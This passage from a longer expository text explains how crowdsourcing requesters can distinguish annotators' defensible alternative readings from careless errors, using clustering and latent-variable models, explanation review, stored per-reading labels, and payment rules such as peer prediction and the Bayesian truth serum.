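Long instructions still have gaps. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, and argue that no guidelines can cover every case. The team that relabelled ImageNet in 2026 had to keep revising its rules as new kinds of picture turned up. If the braking team writes that statues do not count as people, a worker will eventually see a street performer who is painted bronze and standing still. A worker who mistakes the performer for a statue has made an error, but one who recognises a living person may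 still wonder whether the rule covers anything that looks like a statue or only actual statues.

A rule can also be clear but wrong for the purpose. Suppose the braking team settles its arguments about partly hidden pedestrians by writing "Count only people whose whole body is visible." Workers would find this easy to apply, so they would agree more often and all pass the gold questions. But a car trained on their labels would learn to ignore a child stepping out from behind a van.

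One task in the dog experiment has a similar problem. Pradhan and colleagues imagined a requester who counts wolves and foxes as dogs because they want to train a model to avoid animals. With borderline examples, up to 91 percent of the labels matched that meaning. But under the same rule, animals that nobody would confuse with a dog counted as "no". A model trained only on these labels could learn to avoid a fox but not a horse, so the requester would have done better to ask about animals.

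Writing the rule down at least lets other people notice such problems, provided the requester publishes the instructions. An engineer who reads "whole body" in them can then decide not to use the dataset. Rädsch and colleagues looked at the medical imaging competitions registered over two years with the field's largest society and found that 76 percent had not reported any labelling instructions, even though the society asks organisers for them.

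## Statistical models that separate readings from mistakes

A requester may still be able to find the second reading in the data after paying for the answers, when it is too late to rewrite the description. Careful workers who share a reading agree with each other even when they disagree with everyone else. Kairam and Heer looked for such groups by clustering workers. Other researchers have built the groups into the model that scores the workers, so that someone with an unusual reading doesn't look like someone who clicks at random.

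### Group size as a measure of reliability

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, assume that a worker who often gives the same answers as many others is reliable, and that a clear task produces a few large groups of answers while a confusing one produces many small ones. Careless workers have no reason to make the same mistakes, so their answers should scatter.

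Random clickers can scatter only if there are enough possible answers. On a single yes-or-no question, a random clicker always falls into one of two groups, and both may be large. Tian and Zhu therefore treat several questions as one task, such as the same question about 12 pictures, and compare workers' whole sets of answers. There are 4,096 possible sets of 12 yes-or-no answers, so two people clicking at random will rarely produce the same one.

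The method first measures the distance D between two workers' answers to a batch. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, D is the number of pictures on which they differ. It then turns the distance into a probability that the two workers belong to the same group:

1 / (1 + exp(βD + β₀))

Since β is positive, the probability falls as the workers differ on more pictures. The values of β and β₀ depend on how much answers vary within a group, how far apart the groups are, and how readily new groups form. The requester sets the variation within a group, and the method estimates the other two from the answers. Nobody has to decide in advance how many groups there are.

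Next, the method adds up each worker's probabilities of sharing a group with everyone in the crowd, counting the worker as 1. The sum is the expected size of that worker's group. Repeating this for every batch gives a matrix with a row for each worker and a column for each batch. The last step finds a reliability score λᵢ for each worker and a clarity score μₖ for each batch whose products come as close as possible to the numbers in the matrix:

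expected size of worker i's group on batch k ≈ λᵢ × μₖ

Mathematicians call this a rank-1 factorisation, because one number per row and one per column have to account for the whole matrix.

Suppose 60 workers with reading A, 40 with reading B and ten random clickers all label the museum batch. A and B readers differ on the 40 statues, and each clicker differs from everyone else on about half the pictures. With the setting Tian and Zhu mostly used, two workers almost certainly share a group if they have the same reading, and almost certainly don't otherwise. The same people also label 100 pictures without statues, on which all the A and B readers agree.

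| Worker | Group size, museum batch | Group size, batch without statues | Reliability compared with an A reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader | 60 | 100 | 1.00 |
| B reader | 40 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Random clicker | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

This separates B readers from clickers much better than filtering by agreement did. The museum batch's clarity score is also only about half the other batch's, so the requester knows where to look for problems.

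But a worker's reliability score rises with the number of workers who share their reading. The B readers made no mistakes, but they score lower than the A readers because there are fewer of them. If everyone had labelled only the museum batch, a B reader would score 0.67, since 40 is two-thirds of 60. A careful worker who was the only one to hold a third reading would score no better than a clicker.

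The method can also miss a reading. If only five of the 100 museum pictures showed statues, A and B readers would differ so little that the method would count them as one group. The B readers would lose nothing, but the requester wouldn't find out about their reading.

Tian and Zhu tested the method on nine tasks, all completed by the same 402 Mechanical Turk workers. In three, workers said which of 12 pictures contained sky, a building or a computer. In four, they counted the objects in a picture, and in two they chose the six most beautiful pictures out of 12. The products of the two scores missed the actual matrix by 27 percent, so Tian and Zhu say the model explains 73 percent of it. The more usual squared measure would give about 93 percent. Neither figure is strong evidence for the theory, because some tasks had much larger groups than others, and a single score per task captures that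 difference whatever its cause.

The workers' answers contained second readings. A large group thought that outer space seen from the Moon was not sky. One of the counting pictures showed 65 small human-shaped drawings. Most workers counted 65 humans, but a small group answered 0, presumably because a drawing is not a human. A team building a braking system would have wanted the answer 0, but Tian and Zhu had fixed 65 as correct, and their method always ranked the workers who said 65 higher because that group was larger.

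The reliability scores seem to measure care as well as popularity. When Tian and Zhu calculated them from the five picture-sorting tasks, the workers with the highest scores usually gave more consistent counts on the four counting tasks than those with the lowest. The ten workers with the highest scores produced counts of 65, 5, 8 and 26 for pictures that showed 65, 5, 8 and 27 objects. The averages for all 402 workers were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

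The clarity scores are harder to interpret. The picture of 27 apples got the lowest score, below the two tasks about beauty, although the counting task has a right answer. The apples varied in size and branches hid parts of them, so people miscounted. A low clarity score can therefore mean that an item is hard, that it is a matter of taste, or that the question has two readings.

### Other ways to model the groups

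In 2010, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, had described each picture as a point in a space of features. Each worker j gives the features certain weights, wⱼ, and has a threshold for saying "yes", τⱼ:

probability of "yes" to picture i = Φ(wⱼ·xᵢ − τⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the picture's position and Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model estimates the positions, weights and thresholds from the answers alone. For the museum batch, the features might be how human-shaped a figure is and whether it is alive. A readers would use only the first feature, and B readers would use both. Consistent workers have large weights, so a B reader can count as competent without agreeing with the A readers.

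In one experiment, workers sorted 200 pictures of invented creatures called greebles into two classes that differed in both height and colour. The researchers told some workers to go by height and others to go by colour, and the model recovered the two groups. The researchers had accidentally worded the colour instructions ambiguously, which led a few workers to swap the classes, and the model identified those workers too.

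Another experiment asked whether 240 pictures contained a duck. The workers fell roughly into three groups: one accepted only ducks, another also accepted grebes (a similar water bird), and the third accepted geese as well. The model's final labels were right for 75.4 percent of the pictures, compared with 68.3 percent for a majority vote. The groups probably differed in their knowledge of birds rather than in how they read the task, since someone who says "yes" to a grebe has most likely mistaken it for a duck. The model can't distinguish a gap in knowledge from a different definition.

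This model needs a lot of answers. The greeble data had 20 workers per picture, and the duck data had 40. Its results can also depend on the starting values. When Tian and Zhu ran it on their counting tasks, it usually gave 65 for the human-shaped drawings, but from some starting points it treated the smaller group as more reliable and gave 0.

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, score workers, items and labels together. They don't want an unclear picture to count against the worker, or a careless worker to make a clear picture look unclear. An item's score is the average similarity between the answers of each pair of workers, weighted by the workers' own scores:

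item score = Σ sᵢⱼqᵢqⱼ / Σ qᵢqⱼ

Workers i and j have quality scores qᵢ and qⱼ. For a yes-or-no question, their similarity sᵢⱼ is 1 if they gave the same answer and 0 if they didn't. A worker's quality is their average agreement with other individuals multiplied by their average agreement with everyone else's combined answers. Both averages give more weight to clear items. A label's score depends on how likely a worker is to choose it when another worker has. Every score starts at 1, and the calculation repeats until they all converge.

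If a large crowd labelled the museum batch, an A reader would get a quality score of 0.86, a B reader 0.73 and a random clicker 0.28. The clear pictures would score 1 and the statues 0.54, so the requester would see which pictures divided people. Each statue would get a score of 0.64 for "person" instead of a single label. That score is the share of workers who chose "person", weighted by their quality; the unweighted share was 0.60. The minority's answers remain in the data but count for slightly less, because the method still measures quality by agreement.

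Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, come closest to the difference between a reading and a mistake. In their model, each worker has a "subjective truth" for each item, which depends on the worker's preferences and the item's features. The worker then gives that answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(e − d)))

where e is the worker's expertise and d is the item's difficulty. For a B reader, the subjective truth about a statue is "no", and only a "yes" would be a mistake.

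Either part of the model can explain the same answers. If three workers say "yes" to a statue and two say "no", they may have different subjective truths, or the statue may be hard to judge and some of them made mistakes. Jin, Zhu and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a few patterns of preference and choosing the number that best predicts answers held back from the model. One pattern worked best on four tasks about facts. On the partly subjective tasks, two patterns always predicted better than one, and three never did better than two. The improvements were small. For example, accuracy on the sky pictures rose from 88.9 to 89.6 percent, and only one task, about beauty, improved by more than one percentage point.

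The model can then give each cluster of workers its own complete set of labels. When the researchers needed one answer per item to compare with an answer key, they used the largest cluster's labels, which again excluded the minority's. They suggest that a requester could instead choose the most expert cluster, which might help if a few experts disagree with many beginners.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues also applied the model to Tian and Zhu's pictures. It rated one picture of an extraterrestrial sky as hard but not very subjective, which they found reasonable because they thought beginners would fail to recognise the sky. Tian and Zhu had treated what looks like the same disagreement as a school of thought. Neither team reports asking the workers what they meant by "sky".

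| Model | Main assumption | What it needs | What happens to a careful minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Careless workers scatter | Every worker answers every question | Gets a lower reliability score |
| Feature space | Workers weigh the same features differently | Many answers per item | Can count as competent, but the output is one label |
| Mutual scores | Agreement shows quality if unclear items count for less | Several workers per item | Gets a lower quality score, but its answers stay in the data |
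| Preferences and difficulty | Workers follow a few patterns of preference | Enough answers per worker to show a pattern | Gets its own labels, unless the requester wants only one set |

### Asking people whether they stand by their answers

All these models infer what workers meant from what they clicked. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues instead asked annotators to explain their labels. They took 500 sentence pairs from a collection in which people had already disagreed about whether one sentence followed from the other. Four people (master's students and the lead researcher) labelled every pair, choosing one or more labels and writing a one-sentence explanation for each.

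At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label for a pair as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. This is very close to checking workers' labels for mistakes against their own readings.

One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents each, and the second sentence said they could cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction because five cents is not $5, but later rejected that explanation. The text gives only the lowest price, so the highest could be anything. Two of the other three people accepted the explanation.

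People stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Removing the other 11 percent raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. So roughly a third of the labels beyond the first for each pair were errors, and somebody still defended the others. The true share of errors may be lower, because people saw their colleagues' explanations before judging their own and may have given up a defensible answer because of them.

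Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether unpopular labels were likely to be errors. They ranked the labels by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen them in an earlier study. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. At least one of the four people had chosen each of the other 65 and still stood by it. Popularity is a useful clue, but a requester who treated every rare answer as a mistake would be wrong about most of them. Ranking by the judgements of the other three people put 47 errors among the 100 most suspect labels, and GPT-4 found 46 after reading the explanations. The share of errors might be different in ordinary data, since the researchers had started with pairs that divided people.

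The procedure took about 41 hours per person and 164 hours in total, or nearly 20 minutes of combined work per sentence pair. A quicker way to learn about people's reasons is to have them highlight the words that led to their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which workers did this for social media posts. When two workers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the words they highlighted overlapped by 59 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for workers who agreed. This suggests that those who disagreed had read the post just as attentively. It doesn't show that they thought hard about the label, because almost anyone would highlight an obvious slur.

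### Testing for one truth or several

In April 2026, Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to ask whether labelling behaves as if each item had one truth that everyone shares, or as if each person had their own. Their basic equation is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where Yᵢⱼₜ is worker i's answer to item j on occasion t, and μⱼ is the item's true label. The other terms are the item's difficulty (βⱼ), the worker's stable tendencies (ρᵢ) and passing lapses (σᵢⱼₜ). To allow for individual truths, they replace μⱼ with

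μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where δᵢⱼ is a lasting difference between worker i's interpretation of the item and the shared one. If most people followed A, δᵢⱼ for a B reader would be zero on living people and large on statues. For actual labels, Chew and colleagues use these quantities to estimate the probability of an error.

They first treated the label whose explanations won the most approval as the truth, and counted every other label as an error. The chance of an error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between people (0.30). The odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items, partly because of how they defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if people had accepted more than one label for it, so at least one person had to differ from the consensus on each of those items. Nobody had labelled the items twice, so their figure for passing lapses, 0.22, actually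 compares two ways of scoring the same answer.

Chew and colleagues then used each person's later verdict on their own explanation as the truth. Now the differences between people were large (a standard deviation of 1.19) and those between items almost disappeared (0.05). They take this as a sign that disagreement comes mainly from stable personal tendencies. But there were only four people, and one who judged their own explanations harshly could produce much of the difference. A person can also reject their own answers more often than others do without reading the task differently.

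The third analysis is the actual test. It estimates the chance that judge k accepts worker i's label for item j:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + workerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The pair term is high when a judge accepts a worker's labels more often than expected from the judge's strictness and the worker's general success. It should be high for a judge and worker who read the task the same way.

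| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The pairing of worker and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| The worker who gave the label | 0.02 | 1% |

According to Chew and colleagues, a task has one shared truth if the item's variance is much larger than all the others, and individual truths if the variances for workers and pairs are much larger than the item's. Neither condition holds here. They still conclude that the data fit individual truths better, citing the differences between judges and the pair effects. Differences in the judges' strictness could reflect lasting differences in interpretation, or some judges might just be fussier than others. The 16 pairs also include each person judging their own labels, so some of the pair effect may come from how people treat their own work.

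The museum batch would be hard to classify too. The pair effects would be large because A and B readers would reject each other's labels for statues, and the item variance would be large because nobody would reject a label for an empty room. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to be mixtures, and they warn that two people may agree because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences. They present the test as evidence about a task rather than proof, and have tried it on only one task.

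They suggest that requesters improve the instructions if the test indicates one truth, and keep the disagreement if it indicates several. That advice would not suit the braking-system team, which needs one rule about statues no matter how stable the two groups are.

### What to keep instead of one label

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that requesters should stop treating disagreement as noise by default. People disagree even on tasks that look purely factual, and someone in the minority may know more than the others, for example when a comment is about their own community. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but the VariErr results support part of its case, since people still defended most of the labels that few others had chosen.

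The simplest alternative to one label is a distribution, such as 60 percent "person" and 40 percent "not a person" for a statue. Researchers can train a model to predict these shares and score it by how close it gets. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes research competitions that use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A model that is certain the statue is a person is off by 0.4 on each label and scores 0.8, while one that predicts an even split scores 0.2. (Lower is better.)

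Estimating shares accurately is expensive. With five workers per picture, the share for a statue could easily come out as 40 or 80 percent by chance. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 92 workers. At two cents an answer, that would raise the cost of labelling 100,000 photographs from $10,000 to $184,000. A requester could save most of that money by hiring extra workers only when the first five disagree.

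A distribution also doesn't record which answers belong together. If 40 percent of workers say "no" to a statue and 40 percent say "no" to a portrait, the two groups may or may not be the same people. The requester can keep that information by storing one set of labels for each reading. The braking team could then use the B labels, and the picture search engine could use the A labels. Storing labels this way requires far fewer answers, because one worker's answer can substitute for another's if they share a reading. With five workers per picture, 91 percent of the statues would have at least one answer from each group.

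The requester still has to work out which group each worker belongs to, which is difficult if borderline items are rare. Suppose each worker in the first photograph job labels 200 of the 100,000 pictures. Each would see an average of 0.6 statues, too few to show a pattern. The requester could show all 2,500 workers the same ten statues for an extra $500. But this works only if somebody has already identified statues as borderline, so it would have to follow a search for borderline items like the one in Find-Resolve-Label.

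NUTMEG groups workers by demographics and estimates separate labels for each group, according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026). That may be useful for offensive language, but there is no obvious reason why people who count statues as persons would be similar in age or sex. Fleisig and colleagues note that demographic traits often predict disagreement poorly even for hate speech. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters people by how much they agree, and notes that earlier methods often needed personal details about workers or extra labels from experts.

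The cheapest option is to publish every worker's separate answers, which the requester has already paid for. Other researchers can then calculate distributions or look for groups. Fleisig and colleagues recommend publishing separate answers where possible and describing how the requester chose and filtered the workers. They also warn that detailed records can expose private information about workers, and they warn against asking minority groups for more work without giving them anything in return.

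A system that keeps several labels still has to choose between them when it acts. A car, for example, must either brake for the bronze statue of a general or keep going. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that many systems have to produce a single output, and that researchers still mostly judge them against majority labels.

### Small groups that look like cheats

The main objection to preserving disagreement is that it may also preserve bad work. Tian and Zhu admit that their method can fail if all the workers collude, or if a task is so hard that most of them make the same mistake. A small group of colluders is also a problem. Suppose five workers have a rare but defensible reading of the museum batch, and five others copy their answers from a friend who clicked at random. Workers within each group agree perfectly, and the groups are the same size, so neither agreement nor size can distinguish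 them.

Requesters can use clear pictures to tell these two groups apart. On the batch without statues, the five careful workers are grouped with everyone else, while the five copiers remain separate. Fleisig and colleagues recommend including such control items, on which no reasonable person would disagree, and showing workers some items twice to check their consistency. They also suggest that requesters specify in advance which answers they will accept. For a painting of a bird, a requester might accept "painting" or "bird" but not "cat".

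Control items won't catch people who copy from a careful friend. The copied answers may all be defensible, but they represent one person's judgement when the requester has paid for five. Workers who consult the same chatbot cause the same problem, and if it has an unusual reading of the task, they will look like a group who arrived at that reading independently. Mistakes on the same pictures can help reveal copying. If two careful workers each make mistakes on 2 percent of pictures independently, they will both make a mistake on the same picture only once in every 2,500 pictures, so several shared mistakes in a batch of 100 would suggest copying, unless those pictures are unusually hard.

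## Payment rules that need no single right answer

A requester who stores a separate set of labels for each reading can still refuse to pay workers who chose the less common reading. But to decide on payment, the requester mainly needs to know whether a worker took care.

### Paying for care

The simplest rule is to pay for everything a worker submits and invite back only the careful ones. At two cents a picture, the museum batch pays $2, and someone who clicks at random gets that only once. The requester can cut the loss to 20 cents per random clicker by starting newcomers on ten pictures. The rule fails if people can easily open new accounts, because they could keep getting paid for random clicks.

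The requester also needs a way to recognise careful work, whichever reading the worker uses. One way is to use only clear pictures as gold questions, so that A and B readers both pass. For data used to train language models, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) similarly recommends gold questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions.

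A requester who hasn't noticed the second reading may think that pictures of statues are clear too. Having ten people label each candidate question would help, since ten workers from the museum pool would all agree about a statue only 0.6 percent of the time.

Requesters can train careless workers instead of barring them permanently. *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Chen and Liu, 2013) proposes giving people training tasks when their work is poor, instead of training everyone at the start. Workers must finish the training before they can take more paid tasks. The paper proves that this can produce good work at very low cost, but it assumes that two workers never submit the same unacceptable answer. If the requester wants A, B readers all submit the same unacceptable answer on every statue. The scheme also withholds pay for unacceptable answers, but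 a requester could drop that part and keep the training, which might be where a B reader first learns the rule about statues.

### Checking workers against themselves

Another way to check for care, without an answer key or anyone else's opinion, is to repeat items. In *Deja Vu*, Williams, Goh and colleagues (2017) tested this with 402 people on Mechanical Turk. Some counted flowers in pictures of pressed plants, and others counted the letter tau in pictures of ancient Greek papyri. Each person saw ten pictures, including one that appeared twice with one or six others in between. For half the people, the second copy was a mirror image. At least 90 percent of each group didn't notice the repeat.

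The paper reports that most workers were perfectly consistent, but in its statistical results only 26 people gave the same count twice for flowers and 40 for taus, out of roughly 200 on each task. A requester who paid only for identical counts would have refused to pay most workers. Some pictures contained dozens of objects, and the gap between the two counts grew with the number of objects, so a slightly different second count is no sign of carelessness. Asking twice should work better for a simple question about a statue.

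People who were more consistent were also more accurate at counting flowers, but not at counting taus. Someone who mistakes another Greek letter for a tau may do so both times. Closeness to the crowd's median count predicted accuracy on both tasks, so a requester who wants the right count should prefer that measure. But a requester who wants to pay for careful work has a reason to use repeated questions, because a B reader who says "no" to the same statue twice passes the check.

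A worker who clicks "no" on every picture also passes, so the requester still needs some clear gold questions. The researchers paid everyone a flat $2, so the study doesn't show what people would do if their pay depended on consistency. Some might write down their answers. Williams and colleagues warn that dishonest workers who spot the repeat may rush through the rest, knowing they have already passed.

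Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue for using repeats when people compare chatbot answers. In their model, a person judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The chances that the person's choice matches an expert's, or their own earlier choice, are

match with expert = (1 + cη) / 2

match with self = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly people and experts lean the same way, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful person changes their mind. If people and experts both split 60 to 40 on every pair, c is only 0.04. A careful person then matches the expert 52 percent of the time, and someone flipping a coin matches 50 percent of the time. If careful people repeat their own choice 90 percent of the time, someone flipping a coin still does so only 50 percent of the time. To tell the two apart with at most a 5 percent chance of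 error either way, the requester would need about 6,800 expert-checked pairs, but only 13 repeated pairs.

Real pairs are usually less evenly divided. Liu and colleagues estimate that even under ideal conditions, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per person on three of the four datasets they examined. They also find that pay should rise steadily with consistency. The requester loses out because they can't see people's effort directly. Quadrupling the number of repeats cuts this loss to about a quarter if pay rises steadily, but only to a little under half if people get a single bonus for passing a threshold.

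These results come from a model in which careless people choose between the two answers at random. A careless person who always picks the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent, unless the requester swapped the answers when repeating the question.

### Letting workers select several answers

A worker who realises that "person" has two meanings can't express this with a single "yes" or "no". In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) let workers select every answer they think could be correct. In one of their examples, workers name the language in a picture. One worker can't decide between Tamil and Hindi, and another can't decide between Hindi and Thai. If each selects both options, the requester can infer that the answer is Hindi.

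A lazy worker could select everything, so the payment has to discourage that. The worker gets nothing if the correct answer is missing from their selection on any gold question. Otherwise, the payment is

α(1 − ρ)ᵉ

where α is the full payment, e is the number of extra answers selected across all the gold questions, and ρ is the penalty for each. With a full payment of $1, a 10 percent penalty, eight languages and five gold questions, someone who selects everything earns about 2.5 cents.

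Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can get every worker to select exactly the answers they consider possible, because some answers may seem possible but extremely unlikely. They therefore assume that a worker gives each answer either a zero probability or a probability greater than ρ. Under that assumption, their rule makes an honest selection the most profitable one. Of all the rules that do this, theirs pays the least to a worker who selects every answer.

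Shah and colleagues tested their payment rule on Mechanical Turk in three experiments with more than 200 workers each, who identified languages, animals or textures. Everyone got a guaranteed 10 cents plus a bonus that depended on one of four payment rules. More than 40 percent of all responses contained two or three selections, and workers answered differently under the researchers' rule than when the bonus was fixed. Nobody complained about the rule. The researchers call the experiments preliminary, and they didn't test whether the final labels improved.

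The rule still assumes that each question has one correct answer, and it can reward guessing when a worker's doubt is about the task itself. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the requester wants A, and eight of the 20 gold questions show statues. Selecting both "yes" and "no" for all eight earns 43 percent of the full payment (0.9⁸). Answering "yes" to all eight has a 60 percent chance of earning the full payment, so guessing pays more on average. The proof assumes that a worker's doubts about different questions are independent, but here all eight answers depend on what the requester wants.

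The requester can accept either answer on borderline gold questions, or promise not to use such questions. Procaccia and Shah (2015) report in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* that some platforms already ask workers to approve several answers, and that counting the approvals is usually, but not always, the best way to pick a winner.

### Peer prediction

Other rules use only the workers' answers, but without paying simply for a match, which Waggoner and Chen showed can draw out no more than common knowledge. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed "peer prediction". The requester uses one worker's answer to calculate how likely a second worker is to give each possible answer, then checks what the second worker actually said. The first worker's score can be

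ln(probability assigned to the second worker's actual answer)

This is always negative, so the requester adds a fixed amount to make the payments positive.

In one of their examples, people rate a product as good or bad. After one good rating, the chance that another person's rating is also good is 71 percent. After a bad one, it is 54 percent. A person who has had a bad experience and gets paid for matching should therefore say "good". With peer prediction, the expected scores are

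honest "bad": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

dishonest "good": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty scores better because a false "good" makes the requester's prediction too confident.

The same rule could reward a B reader for saying "no" to the bronze general, but only if the worker's reading helps predict what others will say. If everyone already knows that 60 percent of workers follow A, another "no" doesn't change the prediction. Both answers then earn the same, so workers have no reason to lie, but also no reason to look at the statue.

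The requester also has to know the probabilities in advance. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, separately for each type of rater if tastes differ, as with fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies. A requester who knew that much about A and B readers could instead clear up the ambiguity by adding a line about statues to the description.

Some later rules compare workers across many items. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called correlated agreement. On a yes-or-no task, a worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same picture, and loses a point if their answer to that picture matches the other worker's answer to a different picture. Workers who click at random or always say "no" average zero. In a large batch with the same mix as the museum batch, an A reader would average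 0.32 points and a B reader 0.28.

That protects B readers fairly well, but one who said "yes" to statues would also average 0.32. The proof that honesty pays covers workers who know only their own "yes" or "no" answer, but a B reader can also see that the picture shows a statue and use that to guess how others will answer.

Honest answers may also stop being the most profitable if the requester pays a bonus for scores above a threshold. The peer truth serum, for example, gives a higher score for matching on a rare answer. Zhang and colleagues show that a worker who always gives the rarest answer scores lower on average but has a better chance of a very high score, so the gamble can be worthwhile. The requester can prevent this by using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, but then workers' earnings depend more on luck.

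Workers can also score higher by agreeing to all give the same answer, whatever they really think. In the product example, if everyone always said "good", each person would score −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if everyone were honest. Miller and colleagues suggest countering this by choosing the second worker at random after all the answers are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and funding each person's payment from the other workers' payments so that the group as a whole can't gain.

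### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the requester to know any probabilities beforehand. Workers give their own answers and also predict what share of the crowd will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean (multiply the n predictions together and take the nth root). Workers also get a score for the accuracy of their predictions, which is the sum over all the answers of

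actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less.

Suppose 40 percent of workers follow B and say "no" to the bronze general, but workers had predicted 25 percent on average. The answer "no" earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and "yes" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The less common answer earns more because it was more common than workers had predicted.

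Workers don't know the result when they answer, so their incentive depends on the result they expect. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so a B reader expects more "no" answers than an A reader does. The average prediction for "no" includes the A readers' lower guesses, so the B reader has reason to think it will be too low. This can make "no" the better choice even for a B reader who expects most people to say "yes". An A reader has the same reason to say "yes".

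The result depends heavily on the predictions, as the table shows for a crowd in which 40 percent say "no".

| Predictions | "Yes" earns | "No" earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone predicts 25% "no" | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Everyone predicts 40% "no" | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone predicts 50% "no" | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| A readers predict 2% "no", B readers 98% | 1.07 | 1.44 |

B readers lose in the third row, which could happen if a forum thread about statues led workers to overestimate how many people follow B. In the last row, neither group has noticed the other's reading. The B readers' answers earn more, but their predictions are further from the truth. If predictions get full weight, A readers lose 0.90 for theirs and B readers lose 1.68, which puts the B readers behind overall. They stay ahead only if the requester gives predictions less than about half that weight.

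The formula can also reward carelessness. Suppose 10 percent of workers click at random, so 5 percent of the crowd says that an empty beach contains a person, but workers had predicted that only 1 percent would say so. The wrong answer earns 1.61 and the right one −0.04. The proof that honest answers earn the most assumes that everyone else is honest, so the requester would still need gold questions to remove the random clickers.

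The original proof also requires a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs. If there are five workers per picture and 25 percent are predicted to answer "no", that answer earns −0.22 when one worker gives it and 0.88 when three do, so a B reader's pay depends mostly on who else happened to see the statue. Versions for yes-or-no questions can work with as few as three people but still assume shared beliefs.

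Collusion is a problem here too. If predictions count fully, the scores of the whole crowd always add up to zero, so workers who all agree to say "no" to everything earn as much in total as honest ones, without looking at the pictures.

### What happened when people were paid this way

Economists and computer scientists have proposed more than 25 such rules, but the experimental evidence that they make people more honest is limited and generally weak. Many of the rules are also hard to explain to the workers who would be paid under them.

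*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which people played a game together over many rounds. Players paid this way learned to coordinate on answers that contained no information. When pay didn't depend on peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. Labelling takes more effort than reporting what you have just seen in a game, so payment might do more good there. But the result is a good reason not to introduce peer prediction where people are already honest.

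The Bayesian truth serum has done better. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people whether they recognised things such as brand names and scientific terms, about a third of which were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones. This is good evidence that the payments can reduce exaggeration, but "Do you recognise this brand?" is much harder to read in two ways than a question about a statue.

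Recent work on preference labels is mostly theoretical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the truth serum and payment for matching as ways to get honest comparisons of chatbot answers, but cites no project that uses them for this. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people. A model's answer scores well if it helps a judge model predict what other models will answer, and the paper uses these scores to evaluate and train models.

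*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check the reliability of ordinary chatbot users, who aren't paid for their labels. Users compare answers from two models, one known to be better, and those who tend to prefer the better model's answers count as more reliable. The comparison works like a gold question, but nobody has to write it. However, it could rate careful users as less reliable if they choose the weaker model's answers because they are shorter.

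No large labelling platform appears to pay workers by peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum. MIT's research page *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, but none on paid labelling. Platforms have used simpler rules, such as Prolific's requirement to pay for honest work and Toloka's automatic acceptance.

Liu and colleagues say the industry usually has experts check preference labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives an example from InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI's researchers tended to reject candidates for the job of comparing the model's answers if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This test decided who was hired rather than who was paid, but it could still have excluded careful people with a different idea of "better". The people hired could ask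 the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.
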